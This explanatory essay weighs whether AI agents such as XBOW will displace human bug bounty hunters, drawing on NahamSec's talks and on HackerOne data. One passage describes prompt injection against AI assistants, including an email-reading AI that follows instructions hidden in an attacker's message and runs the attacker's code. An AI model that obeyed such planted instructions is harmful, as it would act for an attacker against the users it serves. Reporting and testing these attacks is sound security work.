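# NahamSec on whether AI will replace human hackers and bug bounty hunters

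## Who NahamSec is and how bug bounties work

Ben Sadeghipour, who works under the name NahamSec, is a bug bounty hunter, teacher and video maker. A bug bounty is a payment an organisation makes to an outsider who reports a valid security flaw under published rules. Hunters look for these flaws full time or on the side. Sadeghipour argues that AI speeds up skilled hunters but does not replace them. The opposing case grew stronger in 2025, when XBOW, an AI system that hunts with little human direction, topped leaderboards on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programmes for other companies. Much of the disagreement depends on what hunters get paid for.

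Google opened its bounty programme in November 2010. According to *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, an economic analysis of bounty programmes, nine of the ten largest American IT companies now run one. However, more than 80% of the Forbes Global 500 had no programme in 2021. HackerOne's recruiting page, *Hack for Good*, reports over $380 million in payments to hackers and over 1,000 active bounty programmes.

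### From a first look to a payment

In an invented example, a hunter tests an online shop that has a bounty programme. She starts with reconnaissance, which means mapping the target's sites, services and features before testing them, and finds an old billing page that the main menu no longer links to. She opens two accounts of her own, buys something small with each, and notices that the web address of every invoice ends in a number. While logged in to the first account, she changes the number in the address to the one from the second account's invoice, and that invoice appears. The shop's software checked that she was logged in but not that the invoice belonged to the account she was using.

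This is an access control flaw, which lets a user see or change what belongs to someone else. Because both accounts are hers, the hunter has proved it without reading a stranger's data. She writes up the steps, the proof and the harm an attacker could do. If the programme cannot reproduce the problem, it may treat the report as a false positive, meaning a reported flaw that does not exist or cannot be exploited.

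The next step is triage, in which the programme or platform checks and ranks incoming reports. GitLab's *HackerOne Process* describes how this works at GitLab, which makes tools for software developers. HackerOne's staff try to validate each report first, and automation handles much of the work on those of medium and low severity. GitLab's security engineers then check whether the report is within the programme's scope, whether the behaviour is a fault or an intended feature, and whether anybody has already reported it. If the report passes these checks, they calculate a severity score, suggest a bounty and give the flaw to the developers to fix. The reporter receives part of the bounty at this point if the flaw is of medium severity or above. After 30 days, GitLab may pay an approved award even if nobody has confirmed the fix. HackerOne now also offers its customers AI tools that help to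 validate reports and spot duplicates.

If another hunter had reported the invoice flaw a day earlier, all this work would normally have earned nothing. Rao explains in *Does it matter who submitted the finding first?* that on the bounty platform Cantina, only the first valid report of an issue can earn money. The rule is hard on hunters, but the alternatives have drawbacks too. A duplicate report usually gives the company no new information, and if every copy earned the full amount, a hunter could pass the finding to a friend and both would collect. If a fixed sum were split equally, a hunter could recruit nine friends to submit the same finding and take most of the money from an honest first finder. A formula that cuts payouts for duplicates steeply enough to prevent this leaves later finders with very little.

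Programmes do make exceptions. When a second report shows a more serious impact, GitLab pays the second reporter the difference between the award for the new severity and the original award. When a duplicate shows that GitLab wrongly dismissed an earlier report, the company reopens the earlier report and also pays the new reporter, $100 for low severity and more for higher severities.

Bounty hunting is therefore a race, and *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* models it as one. In the model, the company's staff and outside hackers search for a single flaw, and each one's chance of finding it first depends on their effort relative to everyone else's. This matters for the argument about AI because a faster competitor can take a hunter's income even if it finds only flaws the hunter would have found anyway.

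### Unpaid programmes and live events

Many organisations run a vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP), which accepts reports of flaws but usually pays nothing. Even so, 47% of HackerOne's community were active on VDPs, according to *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021). Of those, 79% took part to learn and 57% to build their reputation on the platform.

Sadeghipour started partly this way. In *Homework for Hackers*, a webinar hosted by PlexTrac, which sells software for security testers, he recalled practising on VDPs while paid programmes helped cover his bills at college. He said he did not want to glorify working for free, but he still suggested VDPs to beginners because they can practise on a real company's systems, and people who hunt for a living tend to look elsewhere.

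Live hacking events are time-limited contests in which invited hunters test a company's systems for bounties. HackerOne planned for 30 to 100 or more researchers at each of its 2025 events. According to HackerOne's *Live Hacking Events*, which is sales material, an event pays out $800,000 on average and typically yields 180 validated reports. That comes to roughly $4,400 a report. Being first also matters less at these events, because HackerOne's *Live Hacking Rules of Engagement* provide for "duplicate windows", periods with special rules for splitting a bounty between hunters who find the same thing.

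### Points and money

HackerOne's main leaderboard ranks hunters by reputation points, which do not directly measure income. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a new account starts with 100 points. A valid report adds 7, a report that does not apply subtracts 5, and spam subtracts 10. A duplicate can add 2. A bounty adds between 10 and 50 more, depending on how it compares with the programme's average. It adds the full 50 if it is at least one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above that average.

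A hunter can earn more money than another but fewer points, as some invented figures show. Suppose a small programme pays $300 on average, with a standard deviation of $150, and a rich one pays $8,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $4,000. A $450 bounty from the small programme brings 50 points, while a $3,000 bounty from the rich one falls into the lowest band and brings 10. A programme's first ten bounties each bring 10 points, whatever their size. HackerOne's *Leaderboards* also offer a view that combines paid programmes with VDPs, so a hunter can climb it with reports that earned no money.

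Point totals can also hide the quality of a hacker's findings. HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* compares two hypothetical hackers, Alice and Bob, who have 141 points each. Alice averages 15.83 points per bounty and Bob 9.5, so her paid findings tend to be more serious. HackerOne calls the average per bounty Impact, which ranges from 0 to 50, and the average per report Signal, which tracks how often a hacker's reports are valid. A hunter, or a machine, can reach a high rank by finding a few severe flaws or many minor ones, and the rank alone doesn't show which.

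### Flaws and the tools that look for them

The invoice flaw is visible because one customer's data appears on another customer's screen. A business logic flaw is a fault in what an application allows, and it is harder to see because only someone who knows what the application is for can recognise it. Suppose the same shop gives free delivery on orders over £50. A customer fills a basket to £60, gets free delivery, then removes a £40 item and pays for the rest with delivery still free. Every page works as programmed, and no error appears. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, described this sort of flaw in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* as a loophole in a workflow that lets an attacker do something unintended.

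The two overlap more than their definitions suggest. Whether a manager may open a colleague's invoices depends on how the company works, so recognising an access control flaw can also require some understanding of the business.

Hunters have long used automated tools. The oldest kind, the scanner, runs a fixed list of checks and compares the replies with known patterns. When a reported bug can be detected without logging in, GitLab's engineers consider adding a template to their scanner so that it catches the next case. A scanner will miss the flaw in one shop's delivery offer because nobody has written a pattern for it.

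A chat assistant such as ChatGPT responds to what the hunter gives it. It can explain an error message or suggest a test, but the hunter picks the target, sends the requests and decides what the results mean. A hacking agent is an AI system that takes over most of those steps, finding and testing flaws with little human direction. A language model proposes an action, and software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next one. Hunters also call these agents "hackbots", a term HackerOne has adopted in *Hacking in the Age of AI*.

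XBOW's system still needs some human direction. Its founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop that a person gives the system a web address and perhaps login details, and that it then runs by itself. People validate the findings at the end, which HackerOne requires for AI-generated reports. The engineering around the model also matters a lot. In a July 2026 commentary on one hackbot, the security training company PentesterLab (2026) wrote that most of the work went into tasks like keeping the bot logged in, choosing targets and trying to disprove its findings. Once the bot could stay logged in reliably, it began to reach the access control flaws that accounted for much of the real impact. An agent may therefore miss a class of flaws because of a login problem that could soon be fixed, so the miss is weak evidence about what the model can understand.

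### Sadeghipour's career and his stake in the answer

Sadeghipour told a podcast run by the security company Delinea that he got into security after someone hacked his servers while he was dabbling in web hosting. He set out to learn how to fix the vulnerabilities, but found them more fun than fixing them. He dropped the interest as a teenager and studied computer science, and bug bounties later brought him back. According to his GOTO conference biography, he began hunting bugs professionally in 2014.

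He has also worked in the industry that pays hunters. Stackforce's *Ben Sadeghipour*, a machine-generated career profile whose dates are only a rough guide, lists him at HackerOne from 2016 to March 2022, where he rose from intern to manager of hacker education, and then as a vice president at Hadrian, another security company, for eight months until December 2022. SANS's *Ben Sadeghipour*, a biography from a security training organisation, names both employers and credits him with helping to find over a thousand vulnerabilities at companies including Amazon, Apple and Airbnb. It also ranks him 25th on HackerOne and 95th on Bugcrowd, a rival platform. The biography is undated but treats the Hadrian job as past, so the ranks probably date from the end of 2022 or later, and they may no longer hold. His earnings are a better guide to his skill. He has made over a million dollars from bounties,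 according to the Phillip Wylie Show's *NahamSec*, a podcast interview from February 2025.

He now hunts bugs on the side. His YouTube channel has more than 188,000 subscribers, according to Snyk's *Ben Sadeghipour (NahamSec)*. He founded NahamCon, an online hacking conference that SC Media's *Ben Sadeghipour* lists among his projects. He is also co-founder and chief executive of HackingHub, which trains new hackers. In the PlexTrac webinar, he estimated that 90% of its material is free.

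Sadeghipour earns money from teaching people to hack, and fewer people will pay to learn a trade that they expect machines to take over. That is a good reason to check what he says about AI against other evidence, but it does not show that he is wrong. He has direct experience of the work, which many people with opinions on the subject lack, and a teacher can sell lessons in AI-assisted hacking as readily as any other kind. He can also have an incentive to praise AI. PlexTrac sells an AI module that helps testers write reports, and its founder promoted it before the webinar ended, so Sadeghipour's praise for AI there suited his hosts.

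His views on AI are spread over several years of talks, interviews and videos, and little of this exists as text. The PlexTrac webinar is the most useful source because it has a full transcript. It is undated, but another speaker mentions OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from September 2024, as new. The Delinea podcast, a Teleport podcast from his time at HackerOne, and an interview that GOTO recorded in Copenhagen while he worked for Hadrian also have transcripts, but these are mainly useful for his career and his craft. *AI-Powered Bug Hunting* (Sadeghipour, 2024), a talk he gave at GOTO Chicago and again in Melbourne that December, addressed AI directly, but its published abstract is only a few sentences long. The Phillip Wylie Show interview has a summary and a list of takeaways, and Snyk's video interview, *How AI Impacts Reconnaissance and Bug Bounties*, has a description and a list of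 chapters. One chapter is titled "AI accelerates, not replaces", which is the most concise written version of his position, though the words may be an editor's.

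## NahamSec's view that AI speeds hackers up without replacing them

In 2024 Sadeghipour presented AI as an aid to hunting. His abstract for his Melbourne talk that December starts with critical flaws in web applications, including ones that expose customers' personal data. It mentions AI only in the last sentence, as a "valuable companion" that helps to generate ideas and solutions. The PlexTrac webinar, probably from autumn 2024, goes into more detail because the host asked him how he used AI in his own work.

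### What the model did and what he did

Sadeghipour told the PlexTrac webinar that he had more or less stopped using Google. Four or five years earlier, a hunter would google a strange error message in quotation marks and hope somebody else had solved the problem. Now he asked a language model from the command line what the message meant. He did the same with raw output from websites he was testing. He still picked the site, sent the request and noticed something worth asking about before using the model to explain the text.

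Sadeghipour also used the model for reconnaissance. Much of this work is guesswork, because a site may have pages that nothing links to. Hunters look for them with a word list of names that developers tend to use, such as "admin" or "backup". Sometimes Sadeghipour had a file name but couldn't work out the rest of its address, so he asked the model to guess. When a target used another language, he gave the model the names he had and asked for more like them. He preferred this to a translation tool, which had no context for what he was trying to do. For a hypothetical Spanish shop, a translation tool would turn "invoice" into "factura", while a model told the purpose of the list could add abbreviations a Spanish developer might use in a web address. Sadeghipour still had to give the model the starting names and the reason for the list, then try its guesses on the site.

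His third example is more favourable to AI. In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), organisers plant flaws in practice systems, and players exploit them to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Sadeghipour's team had no idea what the flaw was in one challenge. When the organisers eventually gave out the source code, he fed it to a model, which correctly suggested path traversal. In this type of flaw, a program uses a visitor's input as part of a file's location without checking it, so typing "../" a few times can let the visitor leave the intended folder and read files elsewhere on the server. He doubted that anything except AI could have produced an answer like that.

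In this case the model did more than speed the players up, since it supplied the idea they lacked. Sadeghipour mostly tests systems without seeing their code, so reading a large amount of it is not his strongest skill. A teammate who reviewed code for a living might have spotted the flaw too. The contest was also easier than a real hunt because the players knew that a flaw existed and had the source code, which hunters testing a commercial website usually lack.

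The last example is from penetration testing, where a company pays a tester a fee to attack its systems and report the results. One Tuesday a client asked Sadeghipour for a report by Friday, when he had expected to have ten more days. He gave Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ten or fifteen bullet points about the findings and asked for an executive summary. He then moved on to other sections, including advice on fixing the flaws. He finished about 30 pages between nine and two on the Friday and called it one of the best reports he had written. The testing was already over, so the model saved him days of writing but didn't find any of the flaws. A friend asked whether he had shared the vulnerabilities with the model. He said he hadn't, and that telling it what the team had found was enough. Some clients might see little difference between sharing the vulnerabilities and describing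 the findings.

In most of these cases he could easily check the answer. A wrong guess at an address leads to an error page, and a tester who has just finished a test can tell when a summary of it is wrong. The best argument for his position is probably that a model helps most when the person using it knows what to ask and notices wrong answers, and both abilities come from experience.

But the argument fits the chat assistants he was using better than hacking agents. An agent tests its own guesses, so it takes over part of the work Sadeghipour did himself in 2024. Nobody in the webinar asked him whether AI would replace hackers, and he made no prediction about it. He did say he was excited to see how much more the new models would let him do.

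### New products to attack

When he discussed the future of bounties in the webinar, he talked mostly about AI as a target for hackers. He said bounty programmes began with websites, then expanded to mobile apps, connected devices and cars, and then blockchain. He thought most new research on web hacking extended earlier work, whereas a new technology brings a "reset" and opens up research nobody has done yet. He expected AI to outlast the earlier trends because it suits more businesses. A hospitality company has little use for a blockchain, but it can use an assistant to help guests with bookings. Banks and shops were already asking hunters to test their AI assistants.

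These assistants have flaws that ordinary websites don't. The best known is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, and the model follows them. Michael Bell, PlexTrac's head of AI, described an attack in which an AI system that read every email in an inbox followed the instructions in an attacker's message and ran the attacker's code.

Sadeghipour said that such work paid well. At the last three or four HackerOne competitions he had attended, AI products had a separate category with a bigger bonus, though he didn't name the companies or give amounts. He thought the bigger bonus was fair because few hunters knew how to do prompt injection and it was hard to find people who wanted to.

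These arguments make a reasonable case that AI increases demand for security testing, but a weaker one that hunters themselves have a secure future. The premium he described came from scarcity, which fades as more people learn the technique, and his own company trains hackers. The new work created by a reset may also not go to people, since an agent can send hostile prompts to a chatbot as well as a person can. His advice was still useful for a hunter choosing what to learn in 2024.

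### Curiosity, context and manual skill

Snyk's undated interview with NahamSec includes a one-minute chapter on whether AI accelerates or replaces hackers. It follows a discussion of the exploits AI is good at finding and precedes longer chapters on the job market and on whether beginners who avoid AI are at a disadvantage. The longest chapter, at just over five minutes, is about incentives in bounty programmes. The chapter titles don't indicate what he expects to happen to jobs or bounties.

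His interview on the Phillip Wylie Show, released on 12 February 2025, gives a firmer idea of his advice, though mostly in the host's words. The listed takeaways include that AI tools can assist hunters but should not replace manual skills, and that hunters should master exploiting flaws by hand before automating. The short quotations from Sadeghipour himself include "You need to understand how web apps work." According to the host's summary, the conversation also stressed creativity, curiosity and continuous learning.

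"Should not replace" is advice rather than a forecast. A hunter who follows it and learns every technique by hand can still lose income to a machine that finds the same flaws sooner. The advice could also be sound even if machines end up finding most flaws, because somebody has to recognise a bad result. Much of the surviving written record of Sadeghipour's view is advice of this kind.

The research Sadeghipour recalled most fondly in the PlexTrac webinar suggests what he means by curiosity. It concerned server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an attacker make a company's server send requests for him, sometimes to internal systems that outsiders cannot reach. Sadeghipour and others realised that features which produce PDFs could have this flaw. For example, if a site turns invoices into PDFs and loads any image they refer to, a customer who can insert an internal address may get the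 server to fetch whatever is there and print it in the PDF. He spent a year studying different PDF libraries and ways to exploit them, and other hunters then used the research to find flaws themselves. None of his examples of using AI involves anything on this scale.

NahamSec said that hackers have random thoughts and try them to see what works. He recalled that when he showed early hacking friends tricks he assumed everybody knew, they asked how he had thought of them, and their tricks surprised him in the same way. If creativity mostly comes from different people trying different things, a language model can supply some of it, and he was already using one for that. The need for somebody to judge which ideas suit a particular target is a better argument for human hunters than creativity is.

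NahamSec covers that judgement in a video for beginners, which daily.dev summarises. He tells new hunters to compare programmes by their bounties, the systems open to testing and how active the company is. He also recommends threat modelling for each company, which means working out what an attacker would want from it and how they might get it. An attacker might want other people's tickets from an airline or the power to move money at a bank, so the same fault can be much more serious at one company than at another.

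The video also includes one of Sadeghipour's own finds, at the drinks company Red Bull, where he could run code on the company's system. He combined a path traversal flaw in a reverse proxy (a server that passes requests on to other servers), an exposed copy of Jolokia (a tool for managing Java programs remotely), and guessed login details for Tomcat (a server that runs Java programs). A hunter who stopped at the first weakness would have had a much less serious report. His skill lay in seeing what each weakness made possible next. But a chain like this is also a sequence of technical steps with a clear test of success, which suits an AI agent better than working out what a business intended.

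### Douglas and the $40,000

In a video called "The Bug Bounty Roadmap I'd Follow If I Started Over (With AI)", Sadeghipour reportedly says that his friend Douglas had made $40,000 the week before from a single programme while using Claude. The video appears in an automatically compiled list, *How I Use Ai For Bug Bounty Bug Bounty Thoughts Information Center*, last updated on 22 May 2026. The list includes a description of the video that mentions "my buddy Douglas" and the $40,000, but it does not name the channel. Second-hand notes on the video identify the speaker as NahamSec and add the details about the single programme and Claude. His interpretation of the case and the roadmap he bases on it are also known from these notes, not from a transcript.

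Douglas is probably Douglas Day, an American bug bounty hunter, judging by his name and line of work. Day gets more than 95% of his income from bounties, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Conversations*, and has an unpaid seat on HackerOne's Hacker Advisory Board. HackerOne also published *Evolving with AI*, a detailed profile of his career by Miller, who works in marketing there. The profile doesn't mention the $40,000 or Claude.

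If it was Day, AI was helping somebody who was already a very good hacker. Miller writes that he worked in application security at several companies and reviewed incoming bounty reports at one of them, the software company New Relic. He opened a HackerOne account in October 2018 and earned his first bounty, $200, two months later. He became the top-ranked outside researcher at Elastic, another software company, then joined it and ran its bounty programme for four and a half years. In September 2025 he won a HackerOne live hacking event in Miami, competing alone, and he went independent that autumn. He had also earned several five-figure bounties, so making $40,000 in a week would be very good for him but plausible.

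How impressive the sum is depends partly on whether the single programme was an ordinary one, open all year, or a live event held for one company. At the live-event average of roughly $4,400 a report, $40,000 is about nine reports, but it could equally be one or two critical flaws at a company that pays well. Nine reports in a short time would suggest that Claude helped Douglas search more widely, while one exceptional flaw would leave open which of them had the idea. There is no public breakdown of which steps Claude took and which Douglas took.

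Sadeghipour described AI as a multiplier of skills that Douglas already had. He thought people were wrong to conclude from the case that AI deserved all the credit, or that it was useless and only the fundamentals mattered.

His reading is plausible, but the case can't confirm it. To confirm it, we would need some idea of what Douglas would have earned that week without Claude, and what a beginner would have earned with it. An expert could succeed with a new tool because it multiplied their skill, or because it did most of the work and they happened to be among the first to try it.

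AI can also push some hunters out by making their rivals faster, even if it doesn't replace hunters in general. Suppose AI lets each person test four times as many ideas. A hunter who used to find five flaws a month now finds 20, and somebody who found none still finds none. But hunters also race each other to find flaws. If two equally good hunters are after the same flaw, each has a 50% chance of being first. If one of them quadruples her effort with AI, she accounts for four fifths of their combined effort, so her chance rises to 80% and the other's falls to 20%. If both do it, they are back at 50% and the company hears about the flaw sooner.

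Sadeghipour had reported in 2024 that AI filled a gap in his team's knowledge during the contest, which the idea of a multiplier doesn't fully describe. Bell said in the same webinar that AI lowers the barrier to entry because testers keep running into technologies they have never seen, and Sadeghipour replied that his experience was similar. If AI fills gaps, people with more gaps may gain more from it. The ideas of multiplying skill and filling gaps fit together best for somebody like Sadeghipour, who knows hacking well and meets an unfamiliar programming language, and less well for a beginner, who also has to rely on the model for the basics.

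In November 2025 Day built a bot that scans bounty programmes while he sleeps and messages him when something looks promising. It found its first valid vulnerability in December. He said the find "felt more special" than his five-figure bounties because it was the first the bot had made autonomously. Miller calls the returns modest so far, and she doesn't explain how much of the bot depends on a language model. Day's skill went into building the bot, so its success is consistent with AI multiplying a hacker's skill, but one hunter with a good bot may also do the searching that several people used to do by hand.

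### Learn the skill, then speed it up

The roadmap in the 2026 video has five parts: foundations, the learning loop, reconnaissance and choice of targets, the hunt, and reporting and growth. In each part, the rule is to learn a skill first and then use AI to speed it up. In reconnaissance, a beginner would find hidden pages by hand until she understood why certain names turn up, and only then ask a model to extend her word list. In reporting, she would learn what a company needs to reproduce a flaw before letting a model write the description.

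The rule protects beginners from submitting a convincing false positive from a model because they can't test it. Sadeghipour had said in the PlexTrac webinar that even people in cybersecurity often make mistakes with AI, and that nobody really knows a technical subject until they can explain it to a nine- or ten-year-old. That test is useful for somebody learning with a chatbot, because reading a fluent answer can feel like understanding it.

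He hasn't always followed the rule himself. In the contest, he gave the source code to a model because reading it would have taken him too long. That was understandable in a contest, but by his 2026 standard he should have learned to review code first. His choice shows how hard it is to say which skills a hunter must learn and which she can leave to a model. He also stopped searching Google for error messages without regret, though that was once a basic skill.

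His advice to beginners changed the most between 2024 and 2026. In the 2024 webinar he recommended YouTube channels, a free list of resources he keeps on GitHub, practice on VDPs, and CTFs with friends on Discord. He told people to keep a regular schedule, because they would forget a technique they learned on Monday and didn't practise until Saturday. He also suggested writing up the challenges they solved, to help others and to understand their own reasoning. None of this advice involved AI, although he had praised it earlier in the webinar. The 2026 roadmap includes AI at every stage.

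His tone also seems to have changed. In 2024 he was listing things that had pleasantly surprised him, and by 2026 he was correcting people who overestimated or underestimated AI. The order in which he recommends learning skills stayed the same, with manual exploitation before automation in the February 2025 takeaways and each skill before its AI shortcut in the roadmap. For a beginner who hopes to earn a living from bounties, that order makes sense only if the skills are still worth paying for once she has learned them.

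## XBOW's climb on HackerOne and the case that agents will displace hunters

Oege de Moor, the founder of XBOW, expects machines to take over much of the work those beginners are learning to do. In *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*, a podcast by Sequoia Capital, which invests in XBOW, the host asked him whether security testing would be one of the first industries that AI completely disrupts. He answered "Absolutely" and said companies would "replace a lot of routine human work with complete automation", freeing people to do the truly creative work.

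He said a typical penetration test costs about $18,000, so companies order one or two a year, while their software keeps changing between tests. A machine could test after every change. He expected automated testing to get cheaper, because a better language model needs fewer attempts to find a working attack. He also expected the market to grow enormously, since AI lets people who know little about security write software, and attackers use AI too.

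His evidence at the time came from an experiment described in *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024). XBOW had testing firms write 104 new capture-the-flag exercises, and he told the podcast that its system solved 85% of them. Five professional testers tried the same exercises, and the best matched that score but took 40 hours, compared with the system's 28 minutes. De Moor had expected the system to take at least a year to match even a mediocre tester. As in the contest Sadeghipour's team played, though, everybody knew there was a flaw to find.

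When XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard in June 2025, others argued that hunters would lose their living, a claim De Moor didn't make. In a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces, one commenter predicted that within about five years companies would flood bounty programmes with AI submissions and crowd out lone hunters and small groups. Another replied that bounty programmes exist to find vulnerabilities, not to support "security artisans".

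That reply is the best argument for displacement. A company that pays for flaws has little reason to care who finds them. If agents report the routine flaws first, hunters will have to earn their living from the ones that take creativity to find, and there may not be enough of those to support everyone.

### How the system hunts

HackerOne hosts hundreds of thousands of possible targets, more than a start-up can afford to attack. According to *The Road to Top 1*, XBOW's account of its climb, language models first read the programmes' rules, with some manual curation. This didn't always work, and one programme that banned automatic scanners removed XBOW. Software then scored each website on signals such as its login forms, its underlying technology and the number of places where it accepts requests. Large companies often keep near-identical copies of a site for testing, so XBOW grouped these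 by comparing their content and screenshots.

XBOW's *AI Hacking Agent and Human in the Loop with Diego Jurado*, a summary of a podcast with one of its researchers, describes the next stage. A coordinating agent gives attack goals to "solvers", each of which pursues one goal with a browser and its own Python programs. On the invented shop from earlier, one solver might work on the product reviews while another tried the search box. De Moor told CyberScoop that each task has a time budget. If a task takes more than 100 attempts, engineers know the system needs adjusting.

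A solver can be wrong about what it has found, so XBOW built "validators" to check. In cross-site scripting, for example, an attacker gets a website to run his script in another visitor's browser, perhaps by hiding it in a product review. If a solver reports that it has done this, a separate program opens the page in a browser and checks whether the script ran. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a professor at New York University who works at XBOW, recommends this kind of check in NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. He said he had given his audience "lots of good reasons not to trust language models" that report a vulnerability. Even so, XBOW says some of its validators use a language model. De Moor put the false positive rate at 0 to 10%, depending on the type of flaw.

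The need for such a check also limits what the system can find, because a program that can detect whether a script ran can't determine whether a shop meant to give free delivery on a £20 order. Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that the flaws these agents find vary a lot in impact but are relatively easy to test for and confirm automatically.

XBOW says that its system "requires no human input", but that is true only between set-up and the final human review. That review could have been a formality, or the reviewers could have picked out the interesting findings and dropped the rest. *The Road to Top 1* doesn't say how many findings the reviewers dropped, so it is hard to tell how good the system was on its own.

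### Reports submitted and accepted

XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports when it announced the US ranking. The company's breakdown of those reports by status adds up to 1,044.

| Status in June 2025 | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged: accepted but not yet resolved | 303 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative: noted, with no action needed | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

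Programmes had accepted 433 of the 886 reports that had received a decision, or about half. Nearly a quarter of the 886 were duplicates, mostly real flaws that somebody else had reported before XBOW.

XBOW also wrote that programme owners had confirmed every submission as a real security issue, which can't be right given these figures. On Hacker News, a commenter called moyix, who wrote as "we" for the company, said that all the vulnerabilities were real. When others pointed to the rejections, moyix blamed duplicates and programmes' policies, such as refusing flaws in third-party software. That is a fair explanation for many of the informative reports. But working out what a programme wants is part of a hunter's job, and hunters earn nothing for a real flaw that the rules exclude.

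Severity figures exist only for the 90 days before the announcement, when programme owners rated 54 of XBOW's findings critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. A third were high or critical, a larger share than the system's critics tend to suggest. The 1,060 reports probably cover a longer period, since these ratings add up to only 885. NYU gives a much lower total of 285 vulnerabilities and doesn't explain the figure.

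TechSpot reported that XBOW's reputation score was nearly 25% above that of its closest human competitor. Waisman (2025) wrote in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the system later reached first place worldwide for the second quarter, just before that August's Black Hat security conference. The quarter had ended in June, so the ranking presumably changed because programmes were still processing reports. Web searches turn up no statement by Sadeghipour about XBOW, though his videos and streams may contain one.

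### Who paid for them

The main objection to the ranking is that it measured reputation, not earnings. Each valid report adds 7 points, so 433 accepted reports add about 3,000 points even if none earns a bounty.

XBOW itself says that the 303 triaged reports came mostly from VDPs, which supports part of this objection, but it doesn't say how many reports earned a bounty. Based on XBOW's HackerOne profile, the essay *be skeptical of milestone announcements by young ai startups* (2026) puts its total bounties at less than $40,000 since it opened its account in February 2024. The essay's author, a former security researcher, is building a company in the same field and so has a reason to play down XBOW's success. But de Moor had already told CyberScoop that the system earned less from bounties than it cost to run.

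A total of $40,000 for 1,060 reports averages less than $38 each. Sadeghipour's friend Douglas reportedly made the same total in a single week with Claude.

Unpaid programmes are easier partly because people who hunt for a living tend to avoid them. One Hacker News commenter noted that Walt Disney had accepted 22 of the 24 XBOW reports it had closed, while the telecoms company AT&T had accepted 3 of 43. Another said that Disney pays no bounties and AT&T pays up to $5,000. Competition for bounties may explain the difference, but a third commenter pointed out that Disney opens far more of its systems to testing and that AT&T's rules exclude more kinds of flaw. Two companies are also too few to show that XBOW does badly wherever it competes for money.

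The types of flaw matter too. The 2026 essay repeats a colleague's claim that cross-site scripting accounted for 90% of XBOW's score. The claim is second-hand and hard to check because most of the reports are private. On Hacker News, moyix agreed that there were many of these flaws, and said this was mainly because they are very common. Amélie Koran, who has worked in security for Walmart and the US government, told CyberScoop that XBOW's finds were mostly "surface material". De Moor disagreed and promised to publish more complex examples.

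XBOW's answer on reputation is that it was testing its system, not trying to make a living. Waisman, its head of security, wrote that the leaderboard was "never the goal in itself" but became a benchmark for whether an autonomous hacker could match a human one. Neither his post nor *The Road to Top 1* addresses the complaint about unpaid programmes. But the company had a reason to use them, because it collected records of the system's work to improve its models, and even unpaid reports could help with that. Investors could cover the cost of this work, which a hunter with rent to pay could not afford.

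The objection refutes the idea that XBOW had beaten professional hunters at their own job. It is weaker against the claim that an agent can find real flaws in live systems it has never seen, since programmes accepted hundreds of the flaws XBOW reported. The high running costs protected hunters in 2025, but de Moor expected those costs to fall.

### HackerOne separates people from collectives

In mid-2025, HackerOne began listing individual researchers on its leaderboard separately from what it calls AI-powered collectives. Its co-founder, Michiel Prins, told CyberScoop that comparing XBOW with one person made little sense because XBOW is a company with several people and venture funding behind it. He added that lots of hackers use AI. The change therefore separates organisations from individuals more than machines from people, and a lone hunter who uses an agent can presumably stay on the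 individual list.

In HackerOne's announcement, Prins said that hackbots do well on flaws with predictable behaviour, such as cross-site scripting, but that individual researchers still find most business-critical flaws. He compared relying on a single hackbot to hiring only one penetration tester. HackerOne sells access to a crowd of hackers, so he had a commercial reason to say that customers still need one. His argument also applies only to using one agent, and a customer could run several different ones.

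The change gives human hunters more recognition, but it doesn't protect their income, because an agent on a separate list can still beat them to a bounty. It also makes later rankings harder to interpret. According to the 2026 essay, mostly the same freelancers led the bounty platforms as before XBOW's announcement, and its author had the impression that they still did most of the work themselves. On HackerOne, however, companies no longer appear in the individual ranking, so people will lead it however well the companies' agents do. XBOW had also stopped trying to climb. In August 2025 Waisman wrote that the company would concentrate on testing customers' software before release, and that its system "augments teams" and doesn't replace researchers.

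Agents could hurt hunters more by testing software before release than by competing with them on the leaderboard. Suppose the invented shop runs an agent on every new version of its site, and the agent catches the invoice flaw before the page goes live. The flaw never reaches the bounty programme, so it doesn't show up on any leaderboard. If many companies did this, hunters would find fewer easy flaws.

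### The Chrome exploit chain

In October 2026 XBOW announced a result that is much harder to dismiss as surface material. Google had paid the company $250,000 for a full chain, a set of flaws that together get an attacker through every layer of protection in the Chrome browser. It was the first such reward under rules Google introduced that April, according to *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026). Google has fixed all three flaws, and XBOW says nobody used them against Chrome users.

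XBOW built the chain between 2 and 7 August with GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that he built the winning chain himself with the agents, but his own account mentions "researchers", so colleagues probably helped.

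The six days came after a lot of preparation. XBOW's staff set themselves the challenge at a meeting in January, and their first full chain took two months. By August they had learned how to organise the work.

The researchers split the job into several narrower searches that ran in parallel, rather than asking one agent for a finished exploit. The agents read Chrome's source code, tested ideas and built working demonstrations. The researchers chose the targets, supplied context, challenged the agents' results, redirected unproductive searches and decided which pieces to combine. They also kept backups for parts of the chain, which saved one version when a flaw it relied on turned out to be already known to Google.

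XBOW stressed that its system ran by itself during the 2025 climb, but here an expert steered the agents throughout, which fits Sadeghipour's idea of AI as a multiplier of skill. If one researcher with agents can do in a week what used to take four people most of a year, though, companies may need far fewer researchers for each exploit, even though none of the work is fully automatic. Whether the others keep their jobs depends on how much more of this work somebody will pay for.

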